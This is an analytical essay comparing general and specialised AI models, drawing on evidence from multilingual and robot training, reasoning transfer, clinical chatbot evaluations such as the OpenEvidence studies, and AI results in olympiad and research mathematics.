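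The saving in weights is much larger, since the general model has 1.4 times as many as a single-language model, while the four separate models have four times as many in total. But every request goes through a model that is 40% larger, so someone who needs only one language uses more compute per word. By the same formula, a model for a hundred languages would have to be about three times the size of a model for one. In principle, the required size could grow even more slowly. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages.

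The average also hides large differences between languages. Longpre and colleagues estimated transfer between 38 languages, using models with 2 billion parameters. A pair scored zero if a model trained equally on both languages needed exactly twice as many tokens as a single-language model to reach the same loss, and below zero if it needed more. Scores averaged −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, while Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner.

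These scores include the harm from sharing a fixed number of weights, so they can be negative even when the other language's data are useful. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also attributes negative effects between languages mainly to limited capacity, along with the quality and distribution of the data. The researchers increased the number of languages from 25 to 400 in models with 3 billion parameters and concluded that the number of languages was not the main problem.

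### One model for many robots

Robots differ in their joints, grippers and cameras, so the same command can have different effects on two robots. Laboratories have therefore usually trained a separate control program for each robot. In *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), researchers from 21 institutions pooled more than a million recorded robot movements from 22 types of robot. They trained shared models on this data and compared them with the methods laboratories had developed for their own robots. The shared model usually did better when a laboratory had little data. For laboratories with a lot of data, a small shared model did not beat the same network trained on that laboratory's data alone, but a much larger shared model did.

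Later work has produced clearer results for walking than for handling objects. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained walking programs on about a thousand simulated robot bodies. The more bodies they included, the better the programs worked on new ones, including two real robots. *H-Zero* (2025) likewise reports that humanoid robots outside the training set walked better when the training covered more types of robot.

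*Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) describes earlier results on handling objects as mixed. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports a result that seems to count against the general approach. It compares two models adapted to the same robot arm. One was first trained on the Open X-Embodiment data, which covers many robots, including that arm. The other was first trained on data from a single, different type of robot. The model trained on many robots learned faster at first, but the model trained on one robot overtook it. The researchers suggest that the quality of the data mattered more than the variety of robots. Since the two datasets differed in both, the experiment doesn't show that variety is harmful, only that better data can outweigh it.

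Data from people can help too. *EWAM* (2026) trained a model on human data before training it on robots. On 50 simulated tasks with a new robot, the model's success rate was 66.9%, against 36.2% for a model with the same amount of robot training but no human data. The model trained on human data therefore had more training in total.

### Reasoning

After a language model learns to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earned a reward, for example by reaching a correct answer. This works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. The case for general models would be stronger if the gains spread to subjects where answers are harder to check.

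Gains from training on one kind of task spread unevenly to others. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they trained on other subjects, but mostly needed direct training to improve at logic, simulation and questions about tables. Training on other subjects also helped much less on the hardest mathematics and programming tests than on easier ones. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model with 4 billion parameters. The model improved at mathematics whether it trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, but it improved at logic mainly when trained on logic, and at puzzles mainly when trained on puzzles.

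Other experiments found wider transfer. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games raised scores by 21.8% in algebra and 13.1% on a set of cognitive tasks, although the model remained poor at the games. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse. The puzzle-solving result conflicts with the one for the 4-billion-parameter model.

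Training on code improved most other skills in a version of one model that developers had already trained to follow instructions. The base version of the same model often did worse, partly because it picked up the rigid format of the code data and the automatic marking could no longer find its answers. Some apparent negative transfer may therefore be a formatting problem that a little more training might fix.

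All these models had trained on text about many subjects before reinforcement learning began. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* attributes the gains in mathematics, code and science to knowledge from this earlier training, which reinforcement learning on any subject can bring out. If so, reinforcement learning on one subject helps a model use its existing knowledge of another, but may add little to that knowledge. That would also explain why scores rose least on the hardest tests. For those tasks, developers still need specialised training, either of the general model itself or of separate specialist models that they later merge.

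### Does one general factor explain benchmark scores?

Comparing finished models provides a different kind of evidence. The research organisation Epoch AI collects models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests, and has calculated how closely 17 benchmarks agree in their ranking of models. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

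Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single number for each model predicts its scores on 39 benchmarks well. It also found a smaller second dimension, called "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compares such results with the general factor of intelligence, or g, which psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer found strong positive correlations among scores on 14 benchmarks, using 39 models from 2019 to 2025.

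Correlations like these can arise without any transfer, so they don't show that improving a model at one thing improves it at everything. For example, a small developer and a large one might each train one network for law and a separate one for medicine, and sell the two as a single product. If the large developer spent ten times as much on each network and got better results in both subjects, law and medicine scores would be perfectly correlated, although nothing learned in one subject helped with the other.

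Real developers similarly train on mathematics, code, science and every other skill that well-known benchmarks measure, so a developer with more computing power, better data or better methods tends to improve its models at all of them together. Epoch AI notes that correlations between benchmark scores are also higher when the benchmarks cover models from many different years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

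The number of factors also depends on which tests researchers include. The *ADELE technical blog* says that one study of language models found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) while another found only one, and attributes the difference to the choice of tests. These comparisons are between general models, so they don't show how well a specialist would do. A chess engine, for example, has no score for law that could be included. To find out whether one skill helps another, researchers have to change what a model trains on and keep everything else the same, as in the experiments on images and languages.

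### What decides whether tasks help each other

Larger models usually suffer less from competition. For example, *English is Not All You Need* (2026) gave existing models further training in a growing number of languages. Only the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got clearly worse as the number of languages grew, and only on one of two tasks. The models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters kept their gains.

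But size doesn't always help. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) trained models with 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters on text and captioned images. A larger share of captions made the models worse at text, and the damage was nearly the same at every size. Both formulas for mixed data predict that it should shrink as models grow. If it stayed constant in much larger models too, a general model would always have a small disadvantage in text. However, an 18-fold range of sizes is too narrow to rule out a slow decline.

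General models have the advantage when data are scarce. Longpre and colleagues compared two ways to build a model for a single language, fine-tuning a general multilingual model and training from random weights. The fine-tuned model was better at first, but the specialist overtook it after between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Training separate weights is therefore clearly better with enough data, although the crossover would probably come later with a better general model. Few specialised tasks have anywhere near that much data. A law firm's archive of leases certainly doesn't, so the firm would do better to adapt a general model. The robot results follow the same pattern, since the laboratories with the least data gained most easily from other laboratories' robots.

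Shared structure also matters, and researchers can measure it. Liew and colleagues estimated how much a token of plain text helps a model learn other kinds of data. For web documents with pictures, it helped as much as 1.34 tokens of such documents. For short image captions, it helped only as much as 0.013 tokens of captions, so matching one token of captions took about 77 tokens of text. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared the kinds of reasoning step that models take in different subjects, using a measure that is zero when the mix of steps is identical. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and code, but 0.69 between code and subjects that depend on factual knowledge.

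Training a model on two tasks with little in common can still improve its performance if one of them is easy. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and Oxford trained models on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion tokens of images. When the images were plain coloured backgrounds, the models' text perplexity was 0.211 lower than that of a model trained on the text alone. With real photographs, it was 0.075 higher. The researchers think that combining text and images helps somewhat in both cases, but that photographs take up so much of the model's capacity that the harm outweighs the benefit.

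A model can learn some shared structure only if its training data connect the two tasks. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, gave small networks pictures of digits and recordings of spoken digits. One task was to give the last digit of the sum of the written and spoken numbers, which cannot be worked out from either one alone. Extra unpaired pictures and recordings made no difference to performance on this task. The networks did no better than chance until they had trained on at least about 2,900 different pairs, with about 40,000 presentations in total. Similarly, a model trained on a million X-rays and a million unrelated patient histories might not learn to make a diagnosis that depends on both.

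## Language models for finance and medicine

Controlled experiments isolate the effect of training data, but most of them use small models. Comparisons between finished products are harder to interpret, though they cover systems that companies have spent heavily on and tasks that professionals do every day.

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model with 50 billion parameters, trained from scratch at Bloomberg, the financial data company, on 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion tokens of general text. On most financial tests, the model beat general models of similar size. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the paper appeared, and *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with Bloomberg's published scores. On questions that require calculations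 from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4 also judged the sentiment of financial news more accurately, while BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people and organisations.

GPT-4's advantage over BloombergGPT shows that training a separate model on an unusually good archive was not enough to make up for a large difference in scale. It does not show that general training beats financial training with equal computing power, because GPT-4 almost certainly used far more, though OpenAI has not published its size. BloombergGPT was also only partly specialised, since about half its training data were general.

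In medicine, three studies from 2026 reported different results for products that doctors already use. Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, found that general models outperformed two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues) found that OpenEvidence outperformed three general models. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues) ranked two medical systems first and second out of ten, but drew no conclusion about medical systems in general.

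### What is specialised in OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is a chatbot that answers doctors' clinical questions and cites medical literature. US doctors send it more than a million questions a day, according to Feng and colleagues. The chatbot is free for doctors and earns money from advertising. UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher Wolters Kluwer Health, costs an individual subscriber about $699 a year.

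Both tools are built on language models, but their architectures, base models and training methods are unpublished, according to the NYU researchers cited in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Two outside descriptions of OpenEvidence differ, though both could be accurate. *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*, by Nobes, Sanders and colleagues, describes it as trained on articles from partners such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which would put specialised knowledge into its weights. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* groups it with tools that use retrieval, which would not require specialised weights.

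OpenEvidence's presentation is easier to observe than its weights. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the paediatrician Joel Selanikio says he gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from general models, partly because it provides references and its layout suits clinicians. The system around the model is therefore specialised, but outsiders cannot tell whether the weights are too. So they cannot tell whether OpenEvidence's successes count against strong scaling, against both forms of the scaling prediction, or against neither.

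### The NYU study

The NYU study first appeared in December 2025 as a smaller comparison, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh et al., 2025). That version reported that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat both clinical tools on 1,000 questions from two public benchmarks. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version on 12 June 2026, with newer general models and a third test. The journal also released the reviewers' criticisms and the team's replies in a *Peer Review File*.

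One of the public benchmarks, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The other, OpenAI's HealthBench, scores written answers against criteria that physicians wrote. The team drew 500 questions at random from each. The third test used 100 questions that NYU clinicians had asked the hospital's private version of GPT. Twelve US physicians scored the answers without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The team also included the summaries that Google shows above its search results for comparison.

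| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | NYU queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500. The gaps on HealthBench were much larger, but the grading was weaker because the three general models being tested also judged the answers, by majority vote.

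The team also tested the systems on the two public benchmarks at different times, collecting the general models' answers in February 2026, OpenEvidence's in September 2025 and UpToDate's in November 2025. Neither clinical tool accepted automated queries, so the team typed the questions into the websites by hand. For the NYU queries, they questioned both tools again in February 2026.

The physicians' ratings are the best evidence in the study, as one reviewer argued and the team agreed. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools overall, though they often disagreed about individual answers, usually by a single point. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84. The team concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge, but that is probably only part of the explanation. If the overall score is a plain average of the four ratings, OpenEvidence averaged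 about 3.37 on the other three, and raising its clarity to that level would still have left it behind Claude's 3.52.

The physicians could also add notes to low scores, and the team later sorted the notes by type of error. OpenEvidence received 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers and 12 of the 33 about missing safety information, but only 4 of the 20 about factual errors. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries, though a refusal may be sensible in a medical tool.

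### Contamination and conflicts of interest

Both companies criticised the study. OpenEvidence's main scientific objection was contamination, where a model's training data include a test's questions and answers. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, said that the general models had been trained on the answers, and that OpenEvidence had chosen not to do this (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*).

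The reviewers had raised the same problem before publication. One thought it highly likely that the general models had trained on the benchmarks, and noted that companies update these models more often, which gives them more chances to train on public tests. Partly in response, the NYU team added the 100 hospital queries, which had never been public. The three general models again scored above the two clinical tools. Contamination can't explain that result, though it may have inflated the MedQA and HealthBench scores.

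In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski points out that OpenEvidence had advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam the previous summer. He asks whether anyone would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if the tool had done badly. The company's marketing makes its objection to exam questions less convincing, although the objection about contamination could still be correct.

HealthBench drew separate complaints. OpenEvidence published an example in which it lost 20% of the score for leaving out a particular email header. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer at Wolters Kluwer Health, said that AI judges tend to reward "family resemblance". The first version of the study was especially open to this criticism because OpenAI had made the benchmark, the only judge and the model that came first. Replacing that judge with a panel from three companies reduced the problem, but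 a reviewer objected that the competitors were still grading themselves. The team agreed to treat HealthBench as supplementary evidence.

OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for automated access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. It asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the article and demanded a public apology. The senior author, Eric Oermann, told Spichak that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the journal and the hospital required. The researchers had submitted the study on 1 December 2025, more than six months before it appeared, but this does not settle the matter without the date of the alleged request.

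The physicians didn't know which system had written each answer, so a motive to favour one side could not easily have affected their ratings, but it could have affected the choice of questions. OpenEvidence complained that the team had not explained how it selected the 100 queries, and UpToDate said that outsiders could not reproduce the sample. The team described the queries as a sample of what clinicians had asked, and published its scoring criteria and some example questions, but not the full set. The researchers were not opposed to specialisation. TechTarget reports that they suggested hospitals develop models using their own data, and use general models alongside them for less sensitive work.

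### The study of OpenEvidence's own queries

Three days after the NYU article came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, according to Palmer. The group released its results less than two weeks later. Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company helped plan the data collection, supplied the main set of questions, recruited the physicians, ran the survey and paid the participants.

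The questions came from one week of June 2026, when doctors sent OpenEvidence more than seven million queries. The researchers excluded follow-up questions and requests for other kinds of work, such as translation, then sampled 100 questions from each of 36 specialties. They had Claude Opus 4.6 slightly reword the questions to remove identifying details. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 US physicians, and 149, or 1.2%, completed the evaluation. About half used OpenEvidence. Each physician saw questions from their own specialty, with two anonymous answers side by side, and said which was better on five measures. They judged 1,156 pairs of answers to 620 questions.

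The general models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search switched on. OpenEvidence has no version numbers, so the researchers recorded only that they used the system available on 15 June. They scored each system by its win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / number of comparisons

A score of zero means physicians preferred a system as often as they rejected it. The first four columns of numbers below are for physicians who saw only the text of the answers, and the last is for those who also saw the citations.

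| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | OpenEvidence, citations shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7% | −2.1% | −1.5% | −21.1% | 35.7% |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6% | 3.5% | −13.7% | −19.4% | 46.2% |
| Quality of sources | 38.8% | −2.7% | −14.1% | −22.1% | 59.3% |
| Completeness | 30.9% | 3.1% | −3.8% | −30.2% | 51.6% |
| Ease of verification | 26.2% | 0.5% | −8.6% | −18.0% | 59.7% |

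These figures measure physicians' preferences, so they don't mean that OpenEvidence was right 25% more often. For accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 15% and saw no difference in 40%. Many preferences were mild. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that a physician had called "much better", OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy fell to 9.6%.

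Showing the citations more than doubled OpenEvidence's lead in ease of verification. This suggests that much of its advantage comes from how the system around the model finds and presents sources. But citations can reveal which company wrote an answer, so the physicians who saw them may have recognised OpenEvidence.

Feng and colleagues checked several other explanations. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, with a win difference of 22.6% for accuracy, compared with 33.8% among account holders. Answer length affected the results too, most of all for GPT-5.5, because its answers were shorter in 83% of its comparisons. When its answer was longer, its deficit in accuracy disappeared. But OpenEvidence kept a lead of 17.2% even when its answer was shorter.

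The company's involvement is a serious weakness, although the researchers reduced its influence. They fixed their statistical plan in advance, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which. They also published the questions, answers and ratings, so anyone can recheck the judgments. The questions may still be biased because they came from doctors who had chosen to ask OpenEvidence, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may send it the kinds of question it handles well. The researchers also gave the general models little guidance on how to answer a clinician, so better instructions might have narrowed the gap.

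### Med Evidence Bench

Med Evidence Bench, the test that Zhao and colleagues built, came from neither side of this dispute. The researchers work at universities and hospitals in China and declared no competing interests. Physicians wrote its 1,536 items in Chinese and linked every medical claim in the marking scheme to a passage in a guideline, textbook or similar source. The items are of three kinds:

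- 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines
- 852 short cases that state the clinical question and give the information needed to answer it
- 365 real laboratory reports, in which the system has to work out for itself what the problem is

An AI judge, gpt-oss-120b, marked the written answers. On a sample of the laboratory reports, it agreed with the majority of three physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. A system's score is the share of available points it earned, with no points for any item on which it made a safety-critical error.

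The two medical systems were OpenEvidence and Baichuan-M4, a Chinese model released in June 2026. Baichuan-M4 is available only as an online service, so outsiders can't inspect its weights either. The eight general systems included GPT-5.6-sol, Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8-Max and two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Baichuan-M4 scored highest at 0.563, followed by OpenEvidence at 0.449 and Kimi-K3 at 0.446.

Baichuan-M4's lead is large, but OpenEvidence's second place depends on whether scores are adjusted for answer length. Longer answers tend to earn more points because they have more chances to meet a criterion. After the adjustment, Kimi-K3 overtook OpenEvidence on the written items as a whole, by 0.411 to 0.385.

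The ranking also changed with the type of question. All ten systems answered at least 97% of the guideline questions correctly. On the short cases, Baichuan-M4 scored 0.658, while OpenEvidence came seventh with 0.363. On the laboratory reports, OpenEvidence came first with 0.447, ahead of Baichuan-M4 with 0.374 and Kimi-K3 with 0.345. A doctor choosing between the two medical systems would therefore need to know what kind of work they would use it for.

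The marking scheme may have helped Baichuan-M4. On the laboratory reports, answers could earn many of the points only by naming their source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the instructions didn't ask for one. An answer that reached the right conclusion from equivalent international guidance could lose those points. Baichuan-M4 was the best of the ten at matching evidence in this way, but the worst at recommending next steps, where GPT-5.6-sol did best.

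Zhao and colleagues did not test the general models with retrieval. OpenEvidence searches the medical literature, so part of any advantage it had may come from comparing a complete product with models that relied on memory. The timing favoured the general models, because the researchers used OpenEvidence in May 2026 and several of the general models came out in July or August. Because they tested only two medical systems, and under different conditions, the researchers concluded that their results could not settle how such systems compare with general models as a class.

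### Why the results differ

The NYU team and Feng's team both used real questions from doctors, but each took them from users of one kind of product. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he looks up simple things such as drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model. If many doctors do the same, the two teams tested different kinds of questions.

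The mix of questions in a study could determine which system physicians prefer overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they prefer OpenEvidence's answer for 70% of simple look-ups and the general model's answer for 70% of difficult cases. They would then prefer OpenEvidence 62% of the time in a sample with 80% look-ups and 20% difficult cases, and the general model 62% of the time if those proportions were reversed. Both results would be correct for their samples without showing which system is better at medicine as a whole.

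Oermann offered a different explanation to Palmer, saying that NYU doctors asked short questions while the questions in Feng's study were far longer. The published examples don't support this well. Feng and colleagues printed a random sample of 20 questions, and most are a single short sentence, such as one asking what size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass.

The two teams also asked physicians to judge different qualities. Only the NYU team scored clarity separately, where OpenEvidence was weakest, and only Feng's team scored the quality of sources, where it was strongest. Both choices are reasonable for a clinical tool, but they pushed the results in opposite directions. They can't fully explain the disagreement, because OpenEvidence also led in accuracy and completeness in Feng's study, and the NYU physicians rated very similar qualities.

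Both teams used HealthBench questions, but their results still differed. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored more than 14 points below every general model on HealthBench. Feng's physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions and preferred OpenEvidence on all five measures, including accuracy, where its win difference was 14.1%. So the source of the questions cannot fully explain the disagreement. The NYU team used AI judges and a fixed list of criteria, while Feng's team asked specialists which answers they preferred. OpenEvidence also had nine months to improve between the two tests.

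Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs of answers to the OpenEvidence queries that the physicians had seen. The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, although GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers and all three disagreed with the physicians about the lower rankings. Using AI judges therefore does not by itself put OpenEvidence last, and the fixed criteria and older version of OpenEvidence may have affected the NYU result on HealthBench more than the AI judges did.

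The clinical tools did better on a different kind of test. The research network ARISE built NOHARM, a safety benchmark, from more than 1,000 questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Palmer reports that four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, while the general models did so in 8.9% to 24.6%. Most of these errors were omitted recommendations. The NYU team had found no significant difference in harmful answers, but its 100 queries were too few to detect a difference as small as that between 5% and 9%.

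These results may not last. None of the three studies tested GPT-6 or Gemini 4, and OpenEvidence changes without announced versions. In a reply to a reviewer, the NYU team accepted that the general models' lead might partly reflect the current pace of investment in them. They wrote that specialised tuning and retrieval could become more valuable if the gains from scale diminish. A clinical tool built on a general model could also adopt each new generation as it appears, and would then improve along with the general models.

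*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most models with medical fine-tuning did no better than several general models. The exception was MedGemma-27B, which often came second. In a separate evaluation, *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma models also beat much larger general models on some medical images. The HIV researchers caution that the models they compared differed in age, size and overall ability, so the comparison does not show that medical fine-tuning is ineffective. The comparison between BloombergGPT and GPT-4 has the same problem.

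A better experiment would start with one general model and add medical fine-tuning, a medical archive and a layout designed for doctors, one at a time. Specialists could then compare each version with the previous one on questions from both kinds of user. OpenEvidence could run much of this on its own system, but outside researchers can't without knowing which model it uses.

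## Olympiad and research mathematics

Developers of mathematical AI have described many of their systems in detail, whereas outsiders cannot see how much of OpenEvidence is specialised. Mathematics also has answers that a computer can check. The leading systems in 2024 were specialised, but by late 2026 general models were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### The specialists of 2024

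The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. They write proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof, on that year's problems.

AlphaGeometry 2 only does geometry. Its symbolic engine applies fixed rules to a figure until it can deduce nothing new, and its language model suggests additions to the figure. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the language model could add the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite corner. The engine can then show that the two halves match, and the proof follows. Harder problems need several additions, so the system searches many combinations in parallel and shares results between the searches.

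Few geometry proofs exist in a form such a system can learn from, so the developers generated their own to train it on. A program drew random figures, used the engine to deduce as much as possible about them, and traced each conclusion back to the points and lines it depended on. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 solved 84% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for its predecessor.

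AlphaProof worked on the other subjects. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each one and learned from every proof that Lean accepted. During the contest, it also trained on variations of the contest problems.

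People translated the contest problems into formal language for both systems. AlphaProof solved three and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one, which earned 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Some solutions took minutes and others up to three days.

### General models at the 2025 contest

A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal score with general reasoning models that read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language.

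| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) | OpenAI's experimental model (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Time | Up to three days for a problem | The students' two sessions | The students' two sessions |
| Language of the proofs | Formal languages | English | English |
| Preparation | Networks trained only for proving theorems | Extra training on proofs, plus sample solutions and general advice on IMO problems as context | General reinforcement learning, with no method specific to the IMO |

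The problems change every year, so the seven extra points are a poor measure of progress. The larger changes were that the models worked within the students' time limit and did not need anyone to translate the problems. Google's model was partly tuned for the contest, through both its training and its context. OpenAI's model was closer to what strong scaling predicts.

The specialised systems had not fallen behind on score, however. Aristotle, which the company Harmonic built to write proofs in Lean, solved five of the six 2025 problems too. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes a much simpler geometry solver that chooses its additions to the figure by hand-written rules, without a neural network. It solved 28 of 30 older IMO problems, and it solved the geometry problems from 2024 and 2025 in less than 20 seconds each.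 Even adding points at random solved 25 of the 30, about as many as the first AlphaGeometry. On those problems, AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine seems to have contributed much more than its trained network.

General models kept improving quickly. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) built Aletheia, a research agent that uses a newer version of Gemini Deep Think to write, check and revise solutions in ordinary language. It scored 95.1% on a set of olympiad-level problems without internet access. The previous best was 65.7%, set by the version of Deep Think that won gold in July 2025.

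### From contest problems to open problems

Contest problems have known solutions that a good student can find in a few hours, while research problems may have no known solution. One might therefore expect specialised AI systems to keep their advantage over general models for longer in research.

The first prominent result came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said it had used a general-purpose reasoning model, without training it specifically for mathematics or adding software to search through proof strategies. Later that year, OpenAI published ten more results from its models in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each of which solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem.

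In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The proof shows that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found it:

1. Researchers gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, all powered by a new internal model. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.
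2. About 100 agents solved a related problem, for fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The researchers gave this solution to the other agents and moved more of them onto Navier–Stokes.
3. The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
4. A group of about 10,000 agents completed the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it.

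Code and web access are useful for many kinds of work, so the tools were not specialised for mathematics. The way the agents were organised was also fairly general, although people steered them towards the most promising problem.

On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 more open problems. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal frontier model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on roughly 9%. One result was a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the hypothesis itself in November.

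OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October and formalised it in Lean the next day. The company published it in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with results in computer science and physics.

OpenAI does not publish the training data for its frontier models, but these models have probably trained on a great deal of mathematics. They can still count as general, since they also write software and answer medical questions. However, these results do not show that a model can succeed at mathematics without mathematical training.

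### The Cohen–Lenstra proof

Google DeepMind's proof of December 2026 relied more on a specialised system around the model. Whole numbers split into primes in only one way. In larger number systems called quadratic fields, this rule can fail, and the class group measures how badly. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of class groups. They predicted that, for imaginary quadratic fields, the class group contains on average exactly 2 elements whose fifth power is the identity, the group's equivalent of 1. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for third powers in 1971, but nobody had proved the one for fifth powers.

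The proof came from Cogentic, a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). A Chinese-language report from 新智元, *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), explains how the team worked. A coordinating agent divided the problem into several directions, and independent agents wrote draft proofs for each. One set of reviewers looked for errors in individual drafts, while another compared drafts from the same round to find shared mistakes. The reviewers treated every step as wrong and every citation as false until they had good evidence otherwise. They could save correct intermediate results from rejected drafts in a permanent record, which also listed dead ends. The coordinator was not allowed to guess the answer or favour an approach.

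Cogentic first proved that the average grows at most very slowly, then that it has a fixed upper limit, then that it is greater than 1, and finally that it equals 2. Pagano studied the finished argument, derived a more general method from it and gave this to the agents, who used it to prove further results. Cogentic also formalised the main theorems in Lean.

The draft-and-review procedure suits mathematics, but most of it would work in any subject where reviewers can find errors. In August, Google (2026) reported that Teamwork, a more general framework for groups of agents, had solved seven open problems with Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model from Google's cheaper line. The company also used Teamwork for systems engineering.

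### What stayed specialised

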